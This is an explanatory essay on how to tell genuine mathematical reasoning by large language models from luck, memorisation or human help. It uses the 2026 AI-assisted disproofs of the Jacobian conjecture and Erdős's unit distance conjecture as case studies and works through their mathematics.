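# Large models, small models and hard conjectures: how to tell mathematical reasoning from lucky or memorised answers

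## The claim and four possible explanations

In 2026, large language models, which are neural networks that produce text, began to settle well-known mathematical questions that had been open for decades. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points in the plane. In July, work with Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 led to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939 (Fortune, 2026).

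An obvious explanation for such results is size. The sharpest version of this explanation compares two models with the same architecture. One, with about a trillion parameters, found counterexamples to a famous conjecture, while the other, with about a million, failed basic puzzles. Parameters are the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. The architecture is the network's design, apart from its size, training data and training method. If the two models differed only in size, the contrast would suggest that scale alone turns a program that fails basic puzzles into one that does research.

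A search found no published experiment that compares two such models. The closest events involving large models are the two disproofs of 2026, and neither included a matching small model for comparison. So the claim is best treated as a hypothesis with two parts, each needing its own evidence, plus an inference from them that size is the cause.

A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians have reason to believe but have neither proved nor refuted. Proving a statement about infinitely many cases takes an argument that covers them all, while a single failing case, a counterexample, refutes it. Take the statement that n² + n + 41 is a prime number for every whole number n from 0 upwards. It holds for 0, 1, 2 and so on through 39, and someone who stopped there might well believe it. At n = 40 the formula gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Finding the 40 takes some search; checking it takes one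 multiplication. A searcher who can check cheaply can afford to guess, and a correct guess looks exactly like a correct deduction once someone has written it down. (Not every disproof is so easy to hit by accident. OpenAI's model had to describe an infinite family of point sets and prove something about all of them.)

### Why the same model gives different answers

Nearly all current language models are transformers, an architecture that weighs how much every earlier word matters to the next one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the stages in which developers train them. In pre-training, the model processes enormous quantities of text, and an algorithm gradually adjusts its parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). The important part of post-training, the next stage, for mathematics is reinforcement learning with verifiable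 rewards. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens whatever tended to produce correct answers. Developers also train models to write out their working, called a chain of thought, before giving a final answer.

The finished network does not output a word. It outputs a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

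pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The temperature, T, is an adjustable setting. When T is near zero, the software almost always picks the top-scoring token; at ordinary values, it sometimes picks less likely ones. It draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A chain of thought can run to a hundred thousand tokens, and an early draw, such as one that leads the model to try small cases first or use a particular theorem, changes the input to every later draw. Two runs (independent attempts started from scratch) can therefore approach the same problem in quite different ways.

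Runs of the same model on the same problem can differ widely. In *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem*, Naskręcki studied eleven runs of one model on a problem he had written himself. The runs had identical conditions, and each used roughly 100,000 tokens of reasoning or more. He divided the official solution into seven steps. All eleven runs found the first two steps at least in part. Only one run fully found the last, a symmetry that simplifies the final calculation, and only that run gave the correct answer. Three others extrapolated from small cases and overshot by 6.4 to 6.8 per cent; two answered zero. Even in the successful run, the model described its result as "our best guess". An observer who saw only one run would have reported that the model solves research problems or that it doesn't, depending on whether it was the successful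 one.

### Differences other than size

Two models whose parameter counts differ by a factor of a million almost always differ in other ways too. The large one has usually been trained on a good part of the public internet, followed by expensive post-training on mathematics. The small one is typically a research model trained on a single task. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the release of Claude Fable 5, lists tool use, five levels of reasoning effort and parallel subagents (copies of the model that work on parts of a job) among the model's features. A million-parameter network ordinarily has none of these.

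*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) is the closest match for the small-model half of the claim. It uses a simple puzzle about a graph, which is a set of points joined by lines. Given the list of lines, the model must decide whether two marked points are connected. A transformer with 10 million parameters, ten times larger than the claim requires, failed to learn the task within 100,000 training steps once n, the measure of the graph's size, reached 7. However, failing to learn a task within a set number of training steps is different from a general-purpose model failing to answer a question.

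Failure on a basic task also doesn't show by itself that a model is too small. The University of Chicago describes an experiment on multiplying two four-digit numbers in which models with two to twelve layers all scored below 1 per cent under standard training. Adding layers did not help, so the researchers looked for the cause in the training method. Large models have gaps too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the abilities of current systems "jagged" because they do very well on difficult benchmarks but still fail some elementary tasks.

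A model's release date is another confound. Li compared openly released models and found that, at a fixed parameter count, scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, rose by about two percentage points a month. A 2026 model can therefore far outscore a 2024 model of the same size. The safety report attributes a growing share of gains since January 2025 to post-training and to test-time compute, the computation a trained model uses on a problem.

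Research mathematics also differs from basic puzzles in almost every respect, including how it is usually scored. A discovery counts if it happens once, whereas a puzzle score is an average over many items. A model that succeeds one time in a thousand would be credited with a breakthrough under the first rule but score close to zero under the second. A fair comparison would give both models the same data, training and allowance for reasoning, and test them on both tasks under one scoring rule.

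### How large is "a trillion"?

Developers do not publish the sizes of their strongest models, so the figure of a trillion parameters is an estimate. *Behold Mythos!* lists both the parameter count and the architecture of Claude Fable 5 as undisclosed. Outsiders therefore cannot confirm that the two models are "of the same architecture", except in the loose sense that both are probably transformers.

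One way to make it is to measure how many obscure facts a model can recall. A model can work out the answer to an arithmetic problem, but it cannot work out the year in which a provincial museum opened; it has to have stored it, and each parameter can store only a few bits. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, put 1,400 such questions, in seven tiers of obscurity, to 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy A rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the parameter count N:

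A = α log₁₀ N + β, with α ≈ 0.159

Every tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to accuracy. To estimate an undisclosed size, Li measures the model's accuracy, A, and solves for its size, N. The estimate is imprecise because accuracy rises with the logarithm of size, so an error of eight points in A multiplies or divides the estimate by about 3.2.

The first version of Li's paper estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has about 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence reran the code and found two faults. The first was in the scoring. Wrong answers lost a point, and the paper stated that a tier's score could fall below zero, but the code raised negative scores to zero. This helped small models, which guess freely when they don't know the answer. Their higher scores flattened the line relating size to accuracy, which made the size estimates for the top models far larger. The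 second fault was in the questions, 131 of which they flagged as ambiguous or wrong. For example, one asked which country Cape Simpson is in and expected Greenland, though Alaska and the Antarctic each have a Cape Simpson too. Correcting both faults lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to around 1.5 trillion. Benjamin and Lawrence took this more than sixfold drop as a sign that the method depends too heavily on arbitrary choices, and did not offer the new figure as the true size.

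Li accepted the points. The revised version drops the penalty for wrong answers, removes 89 questions and gives ranges instead of single estimates. GPT-5.5 is put at 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters, and Claude Fable 5 at 1.1 to 11.2 trillion, with a central figure of 3.5 trillion. Even these ranges are probably too narrow, because only two of the models used to fit the line have a trillion parameters or more. Refusals also distort the estimates. Claude Opus 4.8 comes out at about 236 billion, well below its predecessor Opus 4.6, most likely because it declines to answer more often.

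"About a trillion" parameters is therefore a defensible order-of-magnitude estimate for Claude Fable 5, though perhaps a low one. No comparable evidence supports that figure for the model behind the unit distance result, which OpenAI described only as an internal general-purpose model. Even a disclosed parameter count could be ambiguous, because many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters to process each token. Factual recall follows the total count more closely than the active count, but the amount of computation per token depends on the active count.

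### Ability, luck, memory and help

Suppose a model does produce a correct counterexample. Four explanations are available, and size enters each of them differently.

The model may be able to solve problems of this kind using procedures it learned in training. Or the success may be sampling luck, because the model had a low success rate per run (the probability that one run solves the problem) but many runs, or because the report covers only the run that worked. OpenAI's model was given the unit distance problem as one of a collection of Erdős problems, and one success is less surprising if the collection was long or the model made many attempts. OpenAI later measured the success rate on this problem at different amounts of test-time compute.

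Memorisation means that the answer, or something close to it, was in the training data, which is usually called contamination. This is hard to argue when a model disproves a conjecture that nobody had publicly refuted, though an obscure paper may contain the key step without its author having noticed the connection. It is more plausible that the model recalled a method. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematical tools in the unit distance disproof were not new, but their application to that problem appears to be. Human mathematicians routinely recall methods too, and doing so should not count as recalling an answer.

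Help can come from people or from software. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) note in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* that the announcement of the counterexample credits the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map. It is not always clear what counts as help. In Anthropic's account of a separate result in number theory, the user mostly sent messages such as "keep going", while the model had subagents review its proofs and downloaded 54 papers to check whether the result was already known. Such encouragement contains no mathematics, but it may still matter because it continues a run that would otherwise have stopped, and the extra computation is itself a resource.

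The explanations differ in what they predict when someone repeats the run, alters the problem, or gives it to an older model.

| Explanation | Repeated runs | Altered problems | Older models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | A fair share succeed, and more do with longer reasoning | Success carries over to variants of similar difficulty | Success falls off along with general mathematical skill |
| Sampling luck | Nearly all fail | Each variant costs a large number of runs again | Similar rare successes, given enough runs |
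| Memorisation | Many succeed, with much the same answer | Success drops when the wording or numbers no longer match the stored text | Failure if the training cutoff comes before the source text |
| Help | Success disappears when the hints or tools do | Success returns if the help does | Older models succeed too, with the same help |

A model's training cutoff is the date after which nothing entered its training data. A model could solve a problem consistently through either ability or memory, so repeating the test doesn't show which it used. Researchers can find out by altering the problem, or by testing a model whose cutoff comes before any text that could have contained the answer.

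Real cases will seldom fit only one row. In Naskręcki's eleven runs, the opening steps look like ability, since every run reached them at least in part, and the last step looks much more like luck. But even a success rate of one in a thousand means training has made the right answer far more likely than it would be by chance, because a program that typed random symbols would not solve the problem in any feasible number of runs.

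### What counts as genuine reasoning

"Ability" is still a vague word, and "reasoning" is nearly as vague. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) surveys definitions in the research literature and concludes that the term's meaning is "not clear at all". A working definition has to be one that evidence can count against, so "genuine reasoning" here means steps that bear on the answer and reliably produce correct results, including on new and altered problems.

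This is close to the standard in *Language and Thought* (2025), which requires consistently good inferences across many domains that go beyond memorisation. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, describes a small-scale version of the test. If only the names in a word problem change, a true reasoner's answer should stay the same, because the mathematics is the same. Under the working definition, neither a single famous counterexample, however hard the conjecture was, nor a single failed puzzle settles whether a model reasons.

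Some philosophers would object to a definition of this kind because they think reasoning is a certain inner process, and good results are at most a symptom of it. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) applies this view to language models. The training text is full of human explanations, so a system that continues text in a likely way will produce something that looks like explanation. It will often write "fire" after "smoke" because the words occur together as cause and effect, without any grasp of combustion. On this account, the inference is "purely statistical", even where an observer can interpret the outcome as reasoning.

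This is partly right. Tests cover finitely many cases, and two systems that agree on all of them may differ on the next one. An account of how each system works would help predict where they differ. But "statistical" describes how the software picks each token from the probabilities, not what computation produced those probabilities. That computation could be a lookup in a table of word associations or something that carries out the algebra. The working definition allows for this difference by requiring that the steps affect the answer. Researchers can test this directly by altering a step in the chain of thought and checking whether the answer changes. Neither such a test nor any number of refuted conjectures will persuade someone who holds that reasoning also requires experience of the physical world.

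## Case report: the Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map takes a list of n numbers and returns another list of n numbers, each computed from the original ones by adding and multiplying. Some of these maps are easy to reverse, such as (x, y) → (x + y², y), where subtracting the square of the second output from the first recovers x, and y is unchanged. The map (x, y) → (x², y) has no inverse, because (2, y) and (−2, y) give the same output.

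The Jacobian determinant is a local test of whether a map is reversible. It is the determinant of the square matrix of partial derivatives of every output with respect to every input. The map is reversible within a small neighbourhood of any point where the determinant is not zero, and it folds or flattens space where the determinant is zero. For (x + y², y), the determinant is 1 everywhere. For (x², y), it is 2x, which is zero at x = 0. The map folds the plane along that line, so points with x = 2 and x = −2 and the same y have the same output.

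If a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse, its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant, because the determinants of the map and its inverse multiply to 1, and two polynomials can do that only if both are constants. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller asked whether the converse holds. The Jacobian conjecture is that it does, so that every polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant has a polynomial inverse. The one-variable case is easy, and *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (Pissolato, 2026) proves it in a few lines. A polynomial whose derivative is a nonzero constant a has the form ax + b, and its inverse is (x − b)/a.

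The variables here are complex numbers, so a polynomial that is never zero must be constant. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Terence Tao (2026) can therefore restate the conjecture without determinants, as the claim that a polynomial map which is invertible near every point is invertible as a whole.

Mathematicians had good reasons to take the Jacobian conjecture seriously and some reasons to doubt it. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) lists partial results, including Wang's proof for polynomials of degree at most 2 and Moh's verification in two variables up to degree 100. Stephen Smale put the conjecture on his 1998 list of problems for the next century. Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner both published proofs that turned out to contain errors. One reason for doubt was that Sergey Pinchuk had found a map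 of the real plane whose Jacobian determinant is never zero but which sends different points to the same point. The determinant was not constant, though, so the map was not a counterexample.

### Checking the map

On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, posted a map in three variables on the social network X. It sends (x, y, z) to (P, Q, R), where

P = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

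Q = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

R = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

To refute the conjecture, the map must send two different points to one image, and its determinant must be a nonzero constant. A pencil is enough for the shared image. At (0, 0, −1/4) every term containing x or y disappears, which leaves (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2) the product xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2, and

P = (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

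Q = −3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) + 3(9/4)(−1/2) = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

R = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The value at (−1, 3/2, 13/2) follows from the value at (1, −3/2, 13/2), because reversing the signs of x and y leaves P unchanged and reverses the signs of Q and R, which are both zero here. Three points therefore map to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map has no inverse.

The determinant at the origin is just as quick to compute. Very close to (0, 0, 0), products of the variables are negligible and the map is approximately (z, y, 2x). The matrix of derivatives has the rows (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 0), and its determinant is −2. Computing the determinant everywhere else takes longer but is mechanical. An algebra program computes the nine derivatives as polynomials, expands the determinant and collects terms. Every term containing a variable cancels, leaving −2.

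Proof assistants, which accept a proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules, give a stricter check. Ramos and colleagues verified the determinant and the shared image in one of them, Isabelle/HOL, and note that versions in another, Lean, appeared on the same day. In *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London says that the Lean check was complete by the time he woke up the next morning.

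A counterexample in three variables gives one in every higher number of variables, because adding variables that the map leaves unchanged affects neither the determinant nor the collision. Alpöge's map does not resolve the two-variable case, which was still open when Gao revised his paper on 4 November 2026.

### What Alpöge and Anthropic have disclosed

"hello there the jacobian conjecture is false", Alpöge wrote in a brief announcement, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. He credited Akhil Mathew, of the University of Chicago, with the question and thanked his "other close friend fable" for working during the football World Cup final. He then gave the formula, but not the prompt, the number of runs or the chain of thought.

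Within days, Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote in Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* that nobody outside knew how Alpöge had prompted the model or what its output looked like. Alpöge did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. In September, Arno van den Essen, who has worked on the conjecture since 1985 and wrote a standard book on it, still found it unclear how Alpöge had arrived at the map, beyond his use of Claude Fable 5. No fuller account seems to have appeared by early December.

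Anthropic was much more open about its number theory result in August. It reported that Claude had worked over two sessions and produced 31 million tokens of output, and that the first 650 ideas had all failed. It also released detailed transcripts and Claude's own explanation of how it reached the result. Alpöge was one of the two company mathematicians who examined that proof.

Without a record of this kind, the July result is hard to place among the four explanations. The prompt may have been one line asking for a counterexample, or it may have contained half of the counterexample's design. Alpöge was capable of supplying such a design, since Roytburg says he spent a decade using algorithms on exactly this kind of problem. He may have started one run or thousands, on this conjecture alone or on fifty others too. The remark about the World Cup final suggests a few hours of work, but it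 comes from a joke and leaves out any work done before the match.

The formula is weak evidence of how it was found. P and Q appear in the post with the factors (1 + xy) and (4 + 3xy) visible, which suggests a structured derivation, because a blind search over coefficients would have produced long sums. But any algebra program can factor a polynomial afterwards, and R is expanded in the post even though it has the most revealing factor of the three.

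### Why the map works: tangent lines to a curve

Mathew told Roytburg, "One can check out that it's correct, but it would be nice to be ..." It took four days for such an explanation to appear. On 23 July the mathematician David Speyer published a geometric explanation that he called the tangent sweep, and Gao's paper works it out in full.

Every point outside a parabola lies on two of its tangent lines. Suppose a map takes a tangent line and a distance along it as inputs, and outputs the point reached. Each point outside the parabola is then the output for two different inputs, so a map built from tangent lines is many-to-one from the start. The remaining work is to make its Jacobian determinant constant.

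For Alpöge's map the curve is a cubic, traced by the point (4w − 3w², w² − w³) as w varies. Its tangent line at w has the direction (2, w). Going t steps along that line leads to the point (X, Y) with

X = 4w − 3w² + 2t

Y = w² − w³ + tw

Eliminating t from the two equations gives w³ − 2w² + Xw − 2Y = 0. For a typical point (X, Y) this cubic has three different roots, so three tangent lines pass through the point and the sweep is three-to-one.

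The determinant of the sweep is 2t, which fails the test because it varies and because it vanishes at t = 0, where the tangent touches the curve. The cure is a third variable and a change of coordinates that cancels the unwanted factor. Set t = 2 − 3xy − x²z and w = t(1 + xy). Then R is exactly tx, Q is X/R, and P is Y/R². By the chain rule, the determinant of the whole map is the product of the determinants of its steps:

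| Step | Factor |
|---|---|
| (x, y, z) → (x, xy, x²z) | x³ |
| → (x, t, 1 + xy) | 1 |
| → (x, t, w), with w = t(1 + xy) | t |
| → (tx, X, Y), the sweep with one extra coordinate | 2t² |
| → (R, X/R, Y/R²), with R = tx | 1/(tx)³ |

Everything cancels except the 2. The outputs are in the order R, Q, P, and swapping R with P changes the sign, which gives −2. The calculation divides by tx, so it assumes that tx is not zero, but a polynomial that equals −2 wherever tx is not zero equals −2 everywhere. This proves by hand what the software had confirmed.

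The last requirement is that dividing by R and R² leaves polynomials. For Q, the division gives (2 + 4u − 3tu²)/x, where u = 1 + xy. At x = 0, t = 2 and u = 1, so the numerator is 2 + 4 − 6 = 0 and the x divides out. The coefficients of the cubic curve are chosen so that the denominators cancel in both P and Q.

As a point approaches the curve, two of its three tangent lines merge, and t goes to zero for both. In the plane, the two inputs would meet at a fold. In the new coordinates x equals R/t, so for any fixed nonzero R both inputs go to infinity instead of meeting. The map is therefore three-to-one without having a fold at any finite point. Keller's condition on the determinant does not rule out inputs going to infinity in this way.

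The explanation also produces collisions that Alpöge did not list. With R = 1, X = −3 and Y = 0, the cubic becomes w³ − 2w² − 3w = 0, which has roots 0, 3 and −1. Working backwards from each root gives the points (−2/3, 3/2, 117/8), (1/6, −3, −90) and (1/2, −3, 18). The map sends all three to (0, −3, 1).

Alpöge's map is one of many counterexamples. The day after the announcement, Gallagher published an infinite family of them in three variables, one for each number of colliding points from three upwards. In Gao's account, they come from the same sweep with curves of higher degree, and Alpöge's map is the lowest case. Gao added examples in four and five variables that are not just three-variable maps with extra coordinates left unchanged. A search for a counterexample therefore had many possible targets, although nobody knew in June that any existed.

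Tao derived the same map in a different way, using the multiplication of polynomials. A cubic polynomial with three distinct roots splits into a linear and a quadratic factor in three ways, depending on which root goes into the linear factor, so multiplying the factors is a three-to-one map. It is also locally reversible as long as the factors share no root, because a slight change in the product moves each root only slightly, and one can still tell which root belonged to the linear factor. The hard part is finding a three-dimensional set of such pairs that ordinary coordinates x, y, z can describe completely. Tao gave one and confirmed it by calculation, but said he had no fully satisfactory geometric explanation of why it works.

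*Divisors in projective bundles over the projective line whose complement is affine* (2026) gives a coordinate-free reason. It credits the geometric picture to Andy Jiang, who posted it one day after Alpöge's announcement and had also found it with AI. The name "human accounts" is slightly loose for this literature, because Gao used Claude Fable 5 for help with proofs and writing, and Tao discussed the problem with a chatbot.

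### An elementary route, with the answer in view

In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, van den Essen (2026) set out to show how someone could have found the map without geometry or AI, using little more than derivatives and simultaneous equations.

He starts from the fact that no component of an invertible map can be a product of two non-constant polynomials. This is because a suitable change of coordinates turns any component of an invertible map into a single variable, which does not factor. So a map with a constant nonzero determinant and a component that factors is a counterexample, and there is no need to find two points with the same image. In Alpöge's map, the component R factors as x(2 − 3xy − x²z).

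The simplest candidate in two variables is x + x²y, but an older theorem by Magnus rules it out. Van den Essen moves to three variables and takes x + x²y + x³z as the third component. He guesses that the other two components have the form a + bz and c + dz, where a, b, c and d are polynomials in x and y. The determinant is then a quadratic in z. Its z² and z coefficients must vanish, and the remaining term must be constant.

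The z² condition holds if b = u³ and d = xu², for any polynomial u in x and y. The z condition, together with another "simplest choice", leads to u = 1 + λxy for some number λ, and to a and c of the form y² and y times quadratics in u. The last condition then comes down to

9λ² + 12λ + 4 = 0

which is (3λ + 2)² = 0. So λ is −2/3, every other coefficient follows, and the determinant is −1/9. Rescaling the coordinates turns the result into Alpöge's map exactly.

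The whole derivation fits on a few pages, and a good undergraduate could follow it. This counts against the view that only an enormous search could have found the counterexample. Lee had suggested that the difficulty lay in navigating a vast space of possible maps, and Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University said the result mostly shows that there are "a lot of polynomials". By Tao's count, a search among general polynomials of this degree would have to make 1,299 coefficients vanish at once, so a blind search would be extremely unlikely to succeed. Once the right form is known, however, the problem reduces to a few equations that a person can solve on paper.

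But van den Essen knew the answer he was working towards. He took the idea of a third component that factors from Alpöge's map, after a former student pointed it out to him. At first he thought that extending x + x²y to three variables was too much to hope for. At half a dozen points he makes a choice because it is the simplest, and someone without the answer could not have known which of those choices led to a dead end. The best evidence that the path is hard to find without knowing the answer is that van den Essen himself worked on the conjecture for four decades and did not find it.

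Other reconstructions are less complete. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, uses simple properties to explain which products of x, y and z appear in the map, but leaves the coefficients as an open problem. In van den Essen's derivation, the equations determine the map's coefficients once he has chosen its form.

So there is a structured way to reach the answer, and Claude Fable 5 may have used one. It may have reasoned about many-to-one maps and cancelled the determinant, much as Speyer's account does, or written down a form with unknown coefficients and had software solve for them. It may have tried many forms, nearly all of which failed. We can't tell which from the finished formula, because the tangent sweep, Tao's multiplication of polynomials and van den Essen's equations all give the same map, up to a change of coordinates.

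### A reconstruction with hints

In *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*, a post on the forum Hacker News, SonOfLilit describes trying to recover the missing reasoning by running two copies of Claude Fable in a loop. The first copy saw the counterexample and wrote instructions for finding it that did not give the answer away. The second copy, which had not seen the counterexample, followed the instructions. When it succeeded, the first copy removed details from them. When it failed, SonOfLilit passed on a status report, and the first copy edited the instructions to prevent the same wrong turn. The second copy eventually found a counterexample.

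The ideas that SonOfLilit lists as important are substantial. The first is to work in three variables rather than two. The second is to look for a three-to-one map, because a two-to-one map will not work. The third is to combine two functions whose determinants are x and c/x, so that the product is constant, and to deal separately with the problem at x = 0. The fourth is to avoid the standard normal forms, which reduce the conjecture to special cubic maps but add variables, and so make a simple example complicated. Specialists had relied on those reductions since the 1980s, and being told to ignore them saves a searcher a great deal of time.

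The experiment shows that Fable can get from a good plan to a working map. It also puts a rough upper limit on the help the model needs. The model may need far less, since SonOfLilit stopped simplifying the instructions in order to sleep. The experiment is poor evidence about the original discovery, because the hints came from a copy of the model that knew the answer, and the loop kept adjusting them until a run succeeded. SonOfLilit, who is not a mathematician, could follow only part of the work, and Anthropic hides the model's full chain of thought, so we have only the visible output even for the successful run.

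A cleaner experiment would leave out the hints. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, almost six weeks before the announcement, so the released version's training data cannot have included the counterexample. Anyone with enough money could ask the model for a counterexample several hundred times, without internet access or any indication in the prompt of whether the conjecture is true, and count the successes.

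## Case report: the unit distance conjecture

OpenAI has run a test of roughly this kind on the unit distance conjecture, which one of its models disproved in May 2026. After checking the proof, the company had its models attempt the problem again with different amounts of test-time compute and plotted how often they succeeded. It also released an edited chain of thought. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) contains a shorter version of the proof, which its nine authors checked themselves, and a signed comment from each of them. Several discuss how the model could have found something that people had missed for eighty years.

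### Erdős's question and his grid

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. For five points the answer is seven. Exact answers soon become too hard to compute, so mathematicians ask how fast the maximum grows as n increases.

A square grid of n points with unit spacing gives about 2n pairs at distance 1. Erdős got more by shrinking the spacing so that some diagonal steps also have length 1, as Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* explains with small numbers. If neighbouring grid points are 1/5 apart, a step of three across and four up has length 1, because 3² + 4² = 5². A point well inside the grid then has 12 others at distance 1. With a spacing of 1/√65 it has 16, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7².

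These partners are more grid steps away, however, so more of them fall outside the grid. In a 16-by-16 grid, a spacing of 1/5 gives 976 pairs, while a spacing of 1/√65 gives only 912. With the best spacing for each n, the number of pairs grows like n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C. The term C/log log n shrinks to zero as n grows, but very slowly.

Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better. In symbols, he conjectured that the maximum is n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) tends to zero as n grows. If he is right, n^1.01, or n raised to any other fixed power above 1, exceeds the maximum once n is large enough. The best proved upper bound, from 1984, is much higher, at about n^(4/3). *A digestion of unit distance constructions* gives one reason why it is hard to lower. If a parabola replaces the unit circle in the problem, n^(4/3) is the right answer, so a better bound would have to use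 some property that circles have and parabolas lack.

Most experts believed the conjecture. Noga Alon, Matija Bucić and Lisa Sauermann had proved a bound of this kind for most other ways of measuring distance in the plane. Erdős eventually offered $500 for a proof or a disproof. On 16 April 2026 Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, listed it among the ten best. He wanted to correct the impression that all of Erdős's problems were trivial, which had spread after AI systems solved some easy ones. Bloom expected AI to make progress on a few of the ten eventually, but not within a month. His opinion of the problem's difficulty is useful because he gave it before he knew the answer.

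### From the grid to the new construction

We can write the grid point (a, b) as the complex number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. When a and b are whole numbers, these are the Gaussian integers. Two points are one unit apart when their difference has absolute value 1, so a good arrangement needs many such pairs.

They come from primes. The number 5 is prime among the ordinary integers, but among the Gaussian integers it splits into (2 + i)(2 − i). Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4i)/5, which has absolute value 1 and is the diagonal step described above. The prime 13 also splits, but 7 does not. For 65 = 5 × 13, there are four ways to multiply a factor of 5 by a factor of 13, and multiplying each product by 1, i, −1 or −i gives the sixteen partners. Each further prime that splits doubles the number of partners but also moves them farther away, which is why Erdős's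 count grows so slowly. With 5, 13, 17 and 29, there are 64 partners, about 179 grid steps away.

OpenAI's model kept the set of primes fixed and changed the number system. A number field enlarges the ordinary fractions by adding roots of polynomials, and its degree is the number of fractions needed to specify one element. The field containing the Gaussian integers has degree 2, since each element a + bi is specified by two fractions, a and b. In a field of degree 2f, a single ordinary prime can split into 2f factors, which form f mirror-image pairs. Each pair gives a separate choice, as 5 and 13 did before. If a factor may appear up to k times, one prime gives (k + 1)^f combinations, so each increase of 1 in f multiplies the number of combinations by k + 1 without using larger primes.

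These factors are usually ideals, which multiply like numbers but need not correspond to actual numbers. Ideals fall into h classes, where h is the class number of the field. At least (k + 1)^f / h of the (k + 1)^f combinations must therefore share a class, and comparing them produces at least that many actual numbers of absolute value 1.

The proof next chooses the points. The field can be placed in the complex plane in f essentially different ways, and recording all f positions at once turns each element into a point with f complex coordinates. In that larger space, the field's integers form a regular lattice. The proof scales this lattice down by a fixed factor, as Erdős did with his grid, and keeps the finitely many points whose coordinates all have absolute value at most R. Taking all the integers inside a disc in the plane wouldn't work, because in a field of high degree any disc contains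 infinitely many of them.

The fields are CM fields, in which a number with absolute value 1 in one coordinate has absolute value 1 in all of them. Adding such a number moves a point by one unit in every coordinate, so a point that starts at least one unit inside the window stays within it. Finally, the proof projects the lattice onto the plane by keeping only one coordinate. Distinct points stay distinct, and every unit step still has length 1.

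There are at most A^f points and, apart from a factor of 2, at least B^f pairs, where A and B are constants. If B is larger than A, the number of pairs is at least the number of points raised to the power log B / log A, again apart from a factor of 2. This exponent is greater than 1 and does not depend on f. If A were 100 and B were 110, it would be about 1.02.

The remaining step is to find fields of ever higher degree for which A and B stay fixed. Usually the lattice gets sparser and the class number gets bigger as the degree rises, which can cancel the gain. Both effects depend on a number called the discriminant, which must not grow faster than r^(2f) for some fixed r. A theorem by Golod and Shafarevich provides infinite towers of such fields, each field containing the one before. The theorem guarantees that a tower never ends if its symmetries are described by d generators and at most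 d²/4 relations. In Alon and colleagues' example, the primes 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17 control the discriminant, and 101 is the prime that splits. This gives five generators and at most six relations, just under the limit of 25/4, or 6.25.

The exponent in this example exceeds 1 by about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is enough to refute the conjecture. Will Sawin of Princeton has proved that an exponent of 1.014 is possible, and The AI Vaults' *The 80-Year-Old Math Problem an AI Just Broke, Explained* reports a later improvement to 1.0318. The advantage over a square grid appears only in enormous sets. Understanding AI drew a shadow of this type with 1,345 points and 5,916 unit distances, while a square grid of 1,296 points has 7,632. Computer experiments with small sets of points would therefore have suggested that Erdős was right.

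### What OpenAI recorded

OpenAI states that the model was not specially trained for mathematics and was not run inside a program that searches through proof strategies. Alon and colleagues write that it generated the proof "in one shot" and that people then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to improve the presentation. According to the website cuberoot.me's summary of the statement on AI use in OpenAI's proof paper, an AI system wrote the problem statement, the model solved it without assistance, and an automated grader marked the solution correct before any mathematician looked at it. If this is accurate, nobody could have steered the model towards number fields, so human help is a poor explanation for the result.

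"One shot" means that nobody intervened during the run, but there could have been more than one run. In the No Priors podcast interview *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown recalls that the company had trained a new model and, out of curiosity, "ran it through some problems". The model found the disproof on a budget he calls "dirt cheap". Neither Brown nor the announcement gives the number of problems or attempts.

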